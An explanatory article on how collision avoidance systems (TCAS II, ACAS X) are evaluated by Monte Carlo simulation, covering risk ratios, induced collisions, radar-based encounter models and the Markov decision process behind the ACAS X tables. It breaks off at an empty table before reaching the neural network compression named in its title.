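# Monte Carlo simulation of aircraft encounters for ACAS X and its neural network compression

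## What a collision avoidance system does and how its risk is measured

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that help prevent mid-air collisions. The onboard equipment tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely within about half a minute, tells the pilot or the autopilot how to manoeuvre. Developers estimate its safety by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws very many aircraft encounters at random from a statistical model of real traffic, simulates each one with and without the system, and counts how often the two aircraft come dangerously close. In 2016 and 2018, researchers replaced the large table used by an early version of ACAS X with neural networks a thousand times smaller, and used such simulations to test how well the networks kept aircraft apart.

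The aircraft that carries the system is the *ownship*, and the aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*. An *encounter* is a stretch of flight, usually about a minute long, in which the two come close enough that the system may need to act.

### The last layer of protection

Several safeguards keep aircraft apart before a collision avoidance system is needed. Airspace rules separate much of the traffic in advance, for example by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. Controllers then keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The collision avoidance system on board acts only when these safeguards have failed, and it decides without help from the ground. Carpenter (2004) stresses in *ACAS safety studies*, a short review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, that planners must show that air traffic control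 is safe enough without the system.

The system on most airliners is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The US Congress made it compulsory after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Suchy (2024), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*, puts the number of aircraft that carry it at about 30,000 worldwide; he manages the TCAS programme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. TCAS II picks its advice by a long list of if-then rules. In ACAS X a table of numbers, which a computer has optimised in advance, takes the place of the rules. The main members of the family are these:

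- ACAS Xa, for airliners, gives the same climb and descend advice as TCAS II.
- ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well.
- ACAS Xr, for helicopters and other rotorcraft, was still under development in January 2026, according to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

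A European Union (2025) regulation requires larger turbine aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, and exempts unmanned aircraft. The neural networks of 2016 and 2018 replaced the table in an early version of ACAS Xu.

### A decision every second

TCAS II and ACAS X both work in one-second cycles. They query the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio devices that reply with an altitude and, in newer models, an identity. The system calculates distance from the delay of the reply and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. The software then uses successive replies to predict when the two aircraft will be closest. In TCAS II, the pilot first hears "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. This alert is a cue to look out of the window, not to manoeuvre. If the situation worsens, an *advisory* follows 15 to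 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It tells the pilot to climb, descend, or do something milder, such as limit the present rate of descent. According to Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, the designers assumed that the pilot would wait 5 seconds, then accelerate at a quarter of a g until the aircraft was climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute.

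A second later, new measurements arrive and the software checks its choice. It can strengthen the advisory, weaken it, or end it with the message *clear of conflict* (COC). In ACAS X, COC is also the name of the output for no manoeuvre. The software can also switch from climb to descend or from descend to climb, which is called a *reversal*. Reversals are very rare in TCAS II because only a few seconds may remain, the pilot has already begun to move the aircraft the other way, and a late change of direction can bring the two aircraft closer together.

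Sometimes, though, TCAS can prevent a collision only by reversing its advisories. On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757, both with TCAS on board, collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The first advisories came about 35 seconds before the collision. The Russian crew had an advisory to climb and the DHL crew one to descend, but the Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. According to Kuchar and Drumm, TCAS did not reverse the advisories because its software projected the Russian aircraft's path as if the crew were climbing, and so predicted enough separation until the last few seconds.

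The accident illustrates the difference between *open-loop* and *closed-loop* testing. An open-loop test checks whether the output is right for a single situation. The advisories in the accident, climb for one aircraft and descend for the other, would have passed. A closed-loop test runs the whole encounter. The ownship responds to the advisory or doesn't, the aircraft's new positions become the next second's input, and the tester judges the outcome. A system can also fail an open-loop test and pass a closed-loop one, because a wrong output that lasts one second may do no harm if the next one is right.

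A closed-loop test needs to simulate more than the avoidance software. Kuchar and Drumm describe a tool at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that ran flight-certified TCAS code together with models of sensor noise, pilot response and aircraft motion. The pilot model matters because, when the laboratory examined real responses to climb advisories around Boston, only 13 per cent met the designers' assumption. In 63 per cent of cases the pilot went the right way but too slowly or too gently. In the other 24 per cent the pilot went the opposite way, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft.

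### Why simulation has to supply the numbers

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate of mid-air collisions between passenger jets at roughly one per 650 million flight hours. Jets fly a little more than 75 million hours a year, so this amounts to one collision worldwide every eight or nine years. Measuring the effect of a software change from accident figures would therefore take decades.

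Even then, it would be hard to conclude much from the figures. The equipment's benefit is the collisions it prevents, and Carpenter points out that nobody can observe and count those. After a real accident, it is also very hard to tell whether the system failed to prevent the collision or caused it.

Near misses are more common than collisions but still too rare for recorded radar tracks to give good estimates of their frequency, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). Flight tests cannot provide good estimates either, because the two major development tests of ACAS Xa comprised a total of 279 scripted encounters, and test pilots have to stay well apart throughout for safety.

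Testers generate as many encounters as they want by sampling from an *encounter model*, a probability distribution fitted to recorded traffic. They simulate each encounter twice from identical starting conditions, once with the collision avoidance system and once without it. By 2007, Lincoln Laboratory's computers could simulate a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

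Testers count *near mid-air collisions* (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Because this definition ignores the shape of the aircraft, the simulator can treat each one as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision.

P(NMAC) is the estimated probability that an encounter ends in an NMAC. If the model draws encounters in their natural proportions, it is simply the number of NMACs divided by the number of encounters. The *risk ratio* then compares the two sets of runs:

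risk ratio = P(NMAC) with the system ÷ P(NMAC) in the same encounters without it

A risk ratio of 1 means the system leaves the risk unchanged, 0.1 means a tenth of the risk remains, and anything above 1 means the system increases the risk. In Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of European airspace, the ratio was about 0.02 when both aircraft carried TCAS and both pilots followed its instructions, but rose to 0.23 when one pilot did not respond. They also simulated TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft whose pilot on the ground reacts with a delay. The ratio climbed steeply once the delay passed 10 to 15 seconds, and with a long enough delay TCAS can add more risk than it removes.

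A risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters used to calculate it, so changing the mix can change the ratio even if the software stays the same. The ratio also doesn't give the rate of collisions per flight hour, which depends on how often such encounters happen.

### Unresolved and induced collisions

NMACs that occur with the system are *unresolved* if they would also have occurred without it, and *induced* if they would not have.

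A collision avoidance system can steer an aircraft into danger when it wrongly predicts another aircraft's path. For example, an intruder may be climbing fast towards the ownship but about to level off a safe distance below it. The software extends the climb in a straight line, predicts that the intruder will pass above, and advises the ownship to descend. When the intruder levels off, the ownship is descending into its path.

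In a hypothetical example, 1,000 encounters are each simulated with and without the system, and 40 end in an NMAC without it, compared with 6 with it. Five of those 6 encounters also end in an NMAC without the system, but the sixth ends safely without it.

| | NMAC with the system | No NMAC with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC without the system | 5 (unresolved) | 35 (prevented) | 40 |
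| No NMAC without the system | 1 (induced) | 959 | 960 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

P(NMAC) falls from 0.040 to 0.006, so the risk ratio is 0.006 ÷ 0.040 = 0.15. Of that, 5/40 = 0.125 is unresolved risk and 1/40 = 0.025 is induced risk. The ratio alone shows that the system removed 85 per cent of the risk, but not that it caused an NMAC on one flight that would have been fine without it. A system that prevented all 40 original NMACs and caused 6 new ones would also score 0.15, though few regulators would consider the two systems equal. Because the totals, 40 and 6, are the same in both cases, only the paired runs can distinguish them.

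The induced share of the risk can be large. Carpenter reports that in 1993 an international panel of experts expected TCAS to resolve 93 of every 100 critical near misses, fail to resolve 7 and induce 4 new ones, which gives a risk ratio of 0.11. A later European study found a risk ratio of 0.229 against intruders without TCAS, including an induced component of 0.137. In that study, TCAS reduced the risk by more than three quarters, but three fifths of the remaining risk was induced.

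Both estimates assume that pilots follow every advisory correctly. When the European study allowed for pilots who ignore advisories and for unequipped aircraft, the overall ratio rose to 0.299, but the induced part fell to 0.045 because an advisory that nobody follows cannot cause a collision.

Carpenter also warns against reading the induced part as a rate. For the same number of induced cases, it is larger in safer airspace, where fewer encounters would end in an NMAC without the system. If only 20 of the 1,000 invented encounters had ended that way, the single induced case would count as 1/20 = 0.05, twice as much as before, although the system behaved no worse.

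Researchers can also use paired runs to compare two versions of the software. After Überlingen, European researchers proposed new reversal rules for TCAS. Lincoln Laboratory tested them by simulating encounters in which one of two equipped aircraft disobeyed its advisory. Among the encounters where the new rules made any difference, they prevented an NMAC in 22 per cent and created one in 2 per cent.

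### Why the alert rate stands beside the risk

A low risk ratio is much easier to achieve if unnecessary alarms are ignored. A system that ordered a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft came into range might have a very low P(NMAC), but airlines would turn it off because it gave too many alarms. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision avoidance systems that worked properly in staged encounters. According to the FAA's 2011 introduction to TCAS II, the agency and the airlines concluded that these systems would produce too many unnecessary alarms in the busy airspace around airports, and that crews would stop believing them.

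Testers therefore also report the *alert rate*, the share of encounters in which the system issues at least one advisory to manoeuvre. In the invented example, 960 of the 1,000 encounters needed no help. One system might alert in 100 encounters and another in all 1,000, with 6 NMACs each. They would have the same risk ratio but alert rates of 10 and 100 per cent.

TCAS II alerts more often than its users would like. Between June 2005 and January 2006, Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory recorded 1,725 advisories around Boston in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. Collisions are so rare that nearly all of these advisories must have involved aircraft that were not going to hit each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in more than four years of US monitoring, where about half of all advisories came while aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically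 and the pilots were watching each other. Suchy reasonably argues that such alerts are unnecessary only in hindsight, but a pilot who has received several of them may hesitate to follow an advisory that is needed to prevent a collision.

This is why Kochenderfer and colleagues report both collision risk and alert counts for an early ACAS X. Its risk ratio was 0.0480, compared with 0.0896 for TCAS. Alerts in the 500-foot encounters fell from 42,079 to 18,598, but on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways they rose from 7,580 to 10,363. The developers also try to keep reversals rare, because pilots trust the system less when an advisory changes direction for no visible reason.

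Limiting alerts also carries risk. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington. The jet's TCAS II gave its traffic warning about 20 seconds beforehand but then no advisory, because it issues none below 900 feet in a descent. Its designers chose that limit to minimise nuisance alerts. Wagner reports that in simulations of the accident's circumstances with ACAS Xa on the jet, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 per cent.

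## Encounter models built from radar data, from the 1980s to 2010

Any estimate of P(NMAC) depends on the encounters simulated, and the people who first assessed TCAS II had few recorded encounters to work from. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the first large study, the FAA's *System safety study of minimum TCAS II* (1984), which relied on a fault tree. A fault tree places the unwanted event, here an NMAC, at the top and the events that would have to combine to cause it below. Analysts keep dividing these events until they reach ones whose probability they can estimate, such as the intruder lacking a transponder that reports altitude.

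Carpenter no longer had copies of MITRE's reports and pieced the results together from committee papers. In 1985 traffic, TCAS would have left 24.9 per cent of the NMAC risk, mostly because many aircraft had no altitude-reporting transponder. If every aircraft had carried one, 5.3 per cent would have remained. MITRE put the induced risk at 1.8 per cent.

MITRE based those figures on two assumptions that, in Carpenter's view, later work showed to be too simple. It assumed that horizontal and vertical miss distances are unrelated in close encounters, and that an aircraft is as likely to level off when another is nearby as when none is. Neither is necessarily true under air traffic control, since a controller may tell a climbing aircraft to level off because another is above it. TCAS can induce a collision in these encounters, so a study with too few of them makes the system look safer than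 it is. MITRE looked for such trouble in 641 aircraft-hours of recordings and found none. But when British researchers ran the TCAS software on encounters from their own radar recordings, the results seemed to contradict MITRE's.

The encounter models were also simple. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) reports that MITRE's came from 12 radar sites and 1,683 encounters and covered only vertical motion. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and EUROCONTROL later added horizontal motion, but their models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension. For example, an aircraft could go from level flight into a descent but could not then climb. Real aircraft often manoeuvre several times in a minute, which matters because a collision avoidance system's tracking software takes time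 to register each change.

In 1997 ICAO made such simulations part of its standards. On a standard encounter model, the risk ratio had to be below 0.18 against an intruder without TCAS, 0.32 against one whose pilot ignored TCAS, and 0.04 if both pilots responded. The European study described earlier, with its ratio of 0.229, used an improved version of this model and about a year of radar recordings. Carpenter reports that many of its statistics still came from small samples. Its developers also had to set the underlying collision rate by hand, at 3 per 100 million flight hours, and the risk ratio was sensitive to that choice.

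### Encounters with and without a controller

In 2006 the FAA and the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security asked Lincoln Laboratory for new models to test both TCAS and future systems for unmanned aircraft. The laboratory built separate models for encounters with and without air traffic control, because the two kinds need different data.

If both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with a controller, the controller has probably noticed the conflict and told at least one pilot to turn or level off before the collision avoidance system acts. The two aircraft's paths are then statistically dependent, and the laboratory calls such encounters *correlated*. To learn this dependence, the modellers need recordings of pairs of aircraft that actually came close.

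In an *uncorrelated* encounter, nobody has intervened. Two pilots flying by sight get in each other's way by accident, or one of the aircraft has no transponder. Neither aircraft's path depends on the other's, so modellers can learn from the tracks of single aircraft and pair them at random. This makes data much easier to get, because every hour of flight is useful, not just the rare minutes in which two aircraft meet.

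The choice of encounter model depends on the aircraft's transponder codes. In the United States, pilots flying under visual flight rules without a controller's help normally set the code 1200, while controllers assign individual codes to the aircraft they are helping. The correlated model applies if both aircraft have transponders and at least one has an individual code.

The laboratory published its *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) with particular attention to unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot on board to look out for light aircraft that no controller is directing. The model also uses its 1200-code tracks to represent aircraft without transponders, whose radar echoes show position but not altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues think this substitution is reasonable for ordinary light aircraft but not for most balloons, gliders and ultralights.

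### From radar tracks to tables of counts

In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe step by step how they built the correlated model. They started with data from more than 120 US radars, collected from December 2007 to August 2008 and covering about 24 million flight hours. Software joined the radar reports into tracks and merged tracks of the same aircraft from different radars.

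It then searched for encounters with a loosened copy of the rule by which TCAS declares a threat. Let r be the horizontal distance between two aircraft and a the vertical distance. A pair counts as an encounter if both of these hold at the same moment:

- horizontally, r ≤ D or (r − D) ÷ closing speed ≤ T
- vertically, a ≤ Z or a ÷ vertical closing speed ≤ T

At the lowest altitudes, D is 0.35 nautical miles, Z is 750 feet and T is 20 seconds. Above 29,500 feet, they increase to 1.5 nautical miles, 850 feet and 40 seconds. For example, two low-flying aircraft 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots (1/12 of a nautical mile per second) just pass the horizontal test, because (2 − 0.35) ÷ (1/12) = 19.8 seconds, which is below the 20-second threshold. The researchers made the rule looser than the real one to keep encounters in which TCAS might react unexpectedly.

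A coarse first search found 5,156,995 candidate pairs. The full test and data-quality checks cut these to 943,386. The researchers then removed the pairs in which both aircraft used code 1200, along with 187,927 that involved formation flight, parallel runways or special-use airspace, such as military training areas. That left 411,867 encounters. To check the search, they used 23 real TCAS advisories near Boston for which they had both aircraft's tracks. The search had found 20 of them.

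Radars report an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds, so the researchers smoothed the tracks and interpolated a position for every second. Altitude needed heavy smoothing because it was recorded in steps of 100 feet. That smoothing probably also softened some abrupt level-offs, which are among the manoeuvres that TCAS handles worst.

They described each encounter by 16 variables and divided the continuous ones into bins:

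- the altitude layer (five, from 1,000 feet above the ground to above 29,000 feet) and the airspace class (B, C or D around airports, or "other")
- for each aircraft, whether its code is 1200, its initial airspeed, its acceleration, its turn rate and its vertical rate
- at the moment of closest approach, the horizontal and vertical miss distances, the angle between the two headings, and whether the lower aircraft is ahead of the higher one or behind it

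The bins form about 450 billion full combinations, more than a million for every recorded encounter, so counting how often each one occurs is impractical. A *Bayesian network* avoids this by linking each variable only to the few others on which it directly depends. For instance, airspace class depends on the altitude layer, and vertical miss distance depends on the layer and both vertical rates. Each variable then needs only a modest table of counts. Earlier modellers had mostly chosen the links by engineering judgement, but Kochenderfer and colleagues used a search program to compare many networks and chose the one with the best statistical score.

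This network supplies the initial state and the geometry at closest approach, and a second, dynamic Bayesian network supplies the changes from one second to the next. An aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its present vertical rate and the altitude layer. Its next turn rate depends on its present turn rate, the layer and the new vertical rate. Earlier values have no effect, so this is a Markov process. Because the rates can change every second, aircraft can now manoeuvre as often as real ones do. But the dynamic network has no links between the two aircraft, so a controller's influence enters only through the initial state and the geometry at closest approach.

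### Drawing one encounter

The first draws below follow a worked example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, but the values from step 4 on are invented. The "higher" aircraft is the one that is higher at closest approach.

1. **Bearing.** The lower aircraft was ahead of the higher one in 206,529 recorded encounters and behind it in 205,338. The program adds 1 to every count, so that nothing is impossible merely because the radars never caught it. "Ahead" therefore has probability 206,530 ÷ 411,869 = 0.501. A random number selects "ahead".
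2. **Altitude layer.** About 7 per cent of encounters took place between 10,000 and 18,000 feet. Suppose the random number selects this layer.
3. **Airspace class.** In this layer the counts are 899 for class B, 12 for C, 0 for D and 27,293 for "other". With 1 added to each, "other" has probability 27,294 ÷ 28,208 = 0.968. Class D still has a chance of 1 in 28,208. "Other" comes up.
4. **The remaining variables.** The program draws each one from the row of its table that matches the values it already has. Suppose the higher aircraft gets a climb of 1,000 to 2,000 feet per minute and the lower one gets level flight.
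5. **Exact values.** The program picks a number at random within each bin, except that a turn or climb bin containing zero gives exactly zero. Say the climb is 1,500 feet per minute, the speeds are 240 and 180 knots, the paths cross at a right angle, and the miss distances are 0.5 nautical miles and 450 feet. The higher aircraft will be at 13,000 feet at closest approach.
6. **Second-by-second changes.** The table for this layer holds 75,704 recorded seconds with a climb in the same bin. One second later the climb was still in that bin 73,743 times, had slowed to the bin below 944 times and had quickened to the bin above 1,017 times. The chance of staying is therefore about 0.974 per second. Suppose both aircraft keep their vertical rates throughout.

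Such a climb has only about a 0.27 chance of staying in its bin for all 49 steps of the encounter, so most of these climbs change noticeably. Level flight is much steadier. In the same layer, a level aircraft starts to climb or descend about once every 260 seconds. The program also occasionally picks a new value within the current bin, about every 19 seconds for vertical rates.

The last step is to place the two aircraft so that they pass at the chosen distance, here 0.5 nautical miles. Suppose the higher one flies north at 240 knots and the lower one flies east at 180. Relative to the higher aircraft, the lower one moves at 300 knots, with components of 240 south and 180 east. At closest approach, the line between them must be perpendicular to this relative motion, because otherwise the distance between them would still be changing. The lower aircraft must therefore be either 0.3 nautical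 miles north and 0.4 east of the higher one, or 0.3 south and 0.4 west. Only the first position matches the bearing from step 1.

The program then starts both aircraft 40 seconds before they pass. The aircraft that will end up higher starts at 12,000 feet, and the other flies level at 12,550 feet, about 3.4 nautical miles away. After 22 seconds the climbing aircraft passes through the other's altitude, and 18 seconds later they pass each other safely. Most encounters from the model are like this one and would end safely without the system's help. They still belong in the test because the system might induce an NMAC.

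The frequency of altitude crossings is also a check on the model, because none of its variables represents them directly. Aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46 per cent of the radar encounters and 11.42 per cent of 10,000 sampled ones. The model matched the radar data less well for encounters in which the aircraft start close together and converge slowly, which made up 0.34 per cent of the radar encounters and 0.56 per cent of the samples. These encounters are rare but difficult for TCAS.

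### The simulator around the model

An encounter from the model specifies what both aircraft would do if no collision avoidance system intervened. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) describes the program that Lincoln Laboratory used to simulate such encounters. The Collision Avoidance System Safety Assessment Tool (CASSATT) moves the aircraft forward in steps of a tenth of a second.

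The chain starts with the sensors, where CASSATT adds errors to the measurements and rounds each reported altitude to the nearest 25 or 100 feet, depending on the transponder. The tracker in the TCAS software estimates the intruder's vertical rate from these reports, and rounding makes that hard. If the steps are 100 feet, the reported altitude of an intruder climbing at 600 feet per minute changes only once every 10 seconds, and the intruder looks level in between.

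The tracker's estimates go to the logic that chooses advisories. CASSATT implements this logic with source code from Honeywell, a manufacturer of TCAS equipment, and the laboratory checked it against several hundred standard test scenarios. The pilot model either responds to an advisory after a delay, accelerating the aircraft towards the required vertical rate, or does not respond. It can also include the chance that the pilot spots the other aircraft, which depends on the distance, the intruder's size and the crew's workload. A model of aircraft motion limits how sharply the aircraft can pitch or bank. The new positions then go back to the sensors.

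### The test of TCAS version 7.1

The first TCAS study to use the new correlated model compared version 7.0 of the software with a proposed version 7.1. The new version added the improved reversal logic that European researchers had proposed after Überlingen and changed the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "level off, level off". European monitoring between 2001 and 2005 had shown that a surprising number of pilots responded to the old wording in the wrong direction, for instance by climbing faster when they should have slowed their climb.

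Espindle and colleagues drew 500,000 encounters, sampling dangerous ones more often than they occur naturally and weighting the results to correct for this. They ran every encounter with different equipment on the two aircraft. The simulated pilots either responded as the designers of TCAS had assumed or did not respond at all. Without TCAS, the probability of a near mid-air collision, P(NMAC), was about 0.003.

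With TCAS on both aircraft and both pilots responding, the risk ratio was 1.61 per cent with version 7.0, 1.59 per cent with version 7.1, and 1.60 per cent with one version on each aircraft. Changing from version 7.0 to 7.1 lowered the ratio from 9.85 to 9.61 per cent when the intruder's pilot ignored the advisories, and from 12.46 to 12.29 per cent when the intruder had no TCAS. The ratios may be higher in the second of these cases because the unequipped intruders reported their altitude in 100-foot steps and the equipped ones in 25-foot steps.

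These differences are small. If the researchers had drawn the half million encounters in natural proportions, about 1,550 would have ended in an NMAC without TCAS and about 25 with either version. The difference between 1.61 and 1.59 per cent would have been a third of one NMAC. The published ratios have no margins of error, so they are weak evidence on their own.

The paired runs make a better case. Espindle and colleagues looked for encounters in which the versions had different outcomes, and calculated how often each version would allow an NMAC that the other would have prevented:

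| Intruder | NMACs that only 7.1 prevents, per billion flight hours | NMACs that only 7.0 prevents, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, pilot responds | 11.8 | 0.67 |
| Has TCAS, pilot ignores it | 187 | 6.3 |
| Has no TCAS | 105 | 1.6 |

When the intruder's pilot ignores TCAS, staying with version 7.0 is therefore about 30 times as risky as upgrading. (The report's text gives 3.7 times, but its own rates work out to 30.) In the same case, when upgrading changed the vertical separation, it increased the separation 91 per cent of the time. Most of the gain came from induced risk, which fell from 4.49 to 4.27 per cent, while unresolved risk barely moved, from 5.36 to 5.34. This is the result one would hope for from better reversals, since an advisory that the system fails to reverse can itself steer an aircraft into an NMAC.

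### How much depends on the encounter model

Espindle and colleagues compared their results with those of a 2005 study that tested the reversal change alone on the older European and MITRE models. Each cell in the table gives the risk ratio in per cent, first with version 7.0 and then with the new software.

| Intruder | Lincoln model | European model | MITRE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, pilot responds | 1.61, 1.59 | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.3, 2.3 |
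| Has TCAS, pilot ignores it | 9.85, 9.61 | 23.1, 20.2 | 9.0, 7.7 |
| Has no TCAS | 12.46, 12.29 | 23.1, 22.1 | 9.3, 9.8 |

For the same version 7.0 software, the risk ratio against an unequipped intruder ranges from 9.3 to 23.1 per cent, depending on the encounter model. On the MITRE model, the reversal change slightly raised this ratio. The choice of encounter model affects the ratio far more than the upgrade does, so a risk ratio means little unless the encounter model is also reported.

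Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the US and European results to level flight. Between 60 and 75 per cent of aircraft in the US model fly level, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European one, and TCAS performs better against level intruders. In the US simulations the risk ratio was 10.81 per cent against level intruders and 16.10 per cent against the others. But level flight can't be the main reason for the gap, because even if only 35 per cent of intruders flew level, the US risk ratio would be about 14 per cent, well short of the European 23. The European data also came from southern England and France and included more traffic around airports, and the two teams processed their radar data differently.

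The models differ even more in how often encounters happen. The US data contained one per 61 flight hours, the European data one per 432. This matters for the absolute risk, which a risk ratio leaves out:

NMACs per flight hour = P(NMAC) × encounters per flight hour

In the US model without TCAS, the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) is 0.0031 × 0.0163, or about one per 20,000 flight hours. With TCAS version 7.1 on both aircraft and both pilots responding, it falls to about one per 1.2 million. Espindle and colleagues warn against applying such averages to airliners. About half of the recorded flight hours were in class A, the high-altitude airspace where airliners cruise, but only 1 per cent of the encounters happened there. Most happened at lower altitudes, in airspace where many light aircraft fly by sight.

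### What the models leave out

The correlated model covers only two aircraft at a time, so it could not be used to test whether an aircraft that levels off unexpectedly under the "level off" change would get in the way of a third. Espindle and colleagues therefore used CASSATT to replay 518 real encounters near Boston in which a pilot had received the old advisory, this time with the surrounding traffic included. CASSATT reproduced the old advisory in 111 of them. The change affected only 28 of those, and 19 of the 28 had a third aircraft nearby. Version 7.1 caused no new advisories against the third aircraft, which is reassuring, although the sample is small.

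All 518 replayed encounters had produced an advisory in reality, but only 239 produced one in CASSATT. Small errors in a radar track can determine whether TCAS issues an advisory, and the researchers expected to reproduce more of the advisories once they added small random shifts to the tracks. Such errors matter less when the simulator draws encounters from a model, since it doesn't have to match a real event. Still, CASSATT missed more than half of the advisories, which is a reason for caution about any single simulated encounter.

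Other omissions were deliberate. Kochenderfer and colleagues removed approaches to parallel runways because pilots there fly close together on purpose. But TCAS does alert on such approaches, so a realistic count of unnecessary alerts requires testing them separately. The model also has no encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground and does not represent specific airways or airports.

Some pilots in the radar data were probably already following TCAS advisories. The researchers could not tell which, because the data did not show what equipment an aircraft carried. They expected this to cause little bias, because US pilots often did not respond to advisories. CREME, a later European adaptation of the model, removes the effect of advisories where the radar recorded them.

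The most important gap for ACAS Xu is that the data contained almost no unmanned aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues thought the correlated model would suit unmanned aircraft if controllers treated them like any other aircraft and they responded in the same way. Otherwise the model would need changes, because unmanned aircraft may turn and climb at different rates. The researchers suggested drawing the unmanned aircraft's values from its own statistics and then drawing the intruder's values to match. They were already building such a model for Global Hawk.

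MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* lists the laboratory's 2009 set of nine networks for gliders, balloons, airships and ultralights, based on more than 96,000 tracks, and its 2010 model for coastal regions. Version 2.0 of the uncorrelated model replaced the coastal model in 2013, and version 2.0 of the correlated model followed in 2018. Later models cover small drones and traffic around airports. Version 7.1 of TCAS came into use in 2010, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

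## The ACAS X lookup tables and how simulation shaped them, 2008 to 2015

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes. TCAS's rules made the work slow. When TCAS declares a threat, it extends the intruder's path in a straight line and calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if the ownship climbed or descended. It chooses the direction that doesn't cross the intruder's altitude if that gives enough separation, then selects the mildest advisory that still achieves it. Real aircraft seldom follow the projected line, so over the years engineers added more rules to handle noisy sensors, slow pilots and late manoeuvres.

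In a 2010 report for Lincoln Laboratory, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues wrote that nobody could say why some of these rules were there, and that a recent correction to one part of the software had caused unexpected trouble in other parts. They proposed that instead of writing rules, engineers describe how aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are, and how bad each outcome is, and have a computer calculate the best advisory for every situation. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed the same approach for unmanned aircraft in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, because engineers would otherwise have to design an algorithm by hand for every combination of sensor and aircraft. The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009.

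### Collision avoidance as a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical description of a series of decisions whose results are partly random. It has four parts: the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the costs. As in the encounter model, earlier states don't affect these probabilities, so the present state must include everything relevant about the past.

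The 2010 report used a simplified problem in which two aircraft approach head-on and can move only up and down. The state consists of:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship
- the time until the aircraft pass, at most 20 seconds
- the vertical rates of both aircraft
- the advisory in force, if any, and how long the pilot will take to respond to it

Every second, the system can do nothing, advise a climb or advise a descent. Small random accelerations change the vertical rates of both aircraft, to represent what the pilots might do. The ownship's pilot responds to an advisory exactly as the designers of TCAS assumed, after a delay of 5 seconds.

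The cost of an encounter is

cost = C + λ × A

where C is 1 if the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system issues an advisory and 0 otherwise. The number λ (lambda) is the price of an alert. If λ is 0.1, ten alerts cost as much as one collision, so an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than ten percentage points.

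Kochenderfer and colleagues varied λ, the penalty for alerting, from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 encounters at each setting. With a low penalty the system alerted very often, and up to 99 per cent of encounters ended safely. With a high penalty it hardly ever alerted, and about 80 per cent ended safely, the same as with no system. People have to choose the setting by deciding how many alerts they will accept for a given reduction in risk, because the mathematics can't determine which setting is right.

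ACAS X has other penalties, including one for reversing an advisory and one for strengthening it. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports example weights from Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA: −1 for a near mid-air collision, −0.01 for an alert, and +0.0001 for clear of conflict. The tiny reward for clear of conflict encourages the system to end an alert once the danger is over.

### Working backwards from the collision

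*Dynamic programming* finds the best action in every state by working backward from the end of the encounter. When the aircraft pass, a collision has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of 0. The computer uses these values to calculate the expected penalty of each action one second earlier, then uses those results for the second before that, and so on.

In a hypothetical example, altitude is divided into bands, and two aircraft collide if they are in the same band when they pass. Each second without an advisory, the ownship has a 50 per cent chance of staying in its band, a 25 per cent chance of moving up one band and a 25 per cent chance of moving down one. With a climb advisory, it has a 20 per cent chance of staying, a 60 per cent chance of rising one band and a 20 per cent chance of rising two. The advisory adds a one-time cost of 0.1. To keep the example short, the pilot responds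 immediately. The table gives the expected costs.

| Ownship's position | No advisory, 1 second before | Climb, 1 second before | No advisory, 2 seconds before | Climb, 2 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
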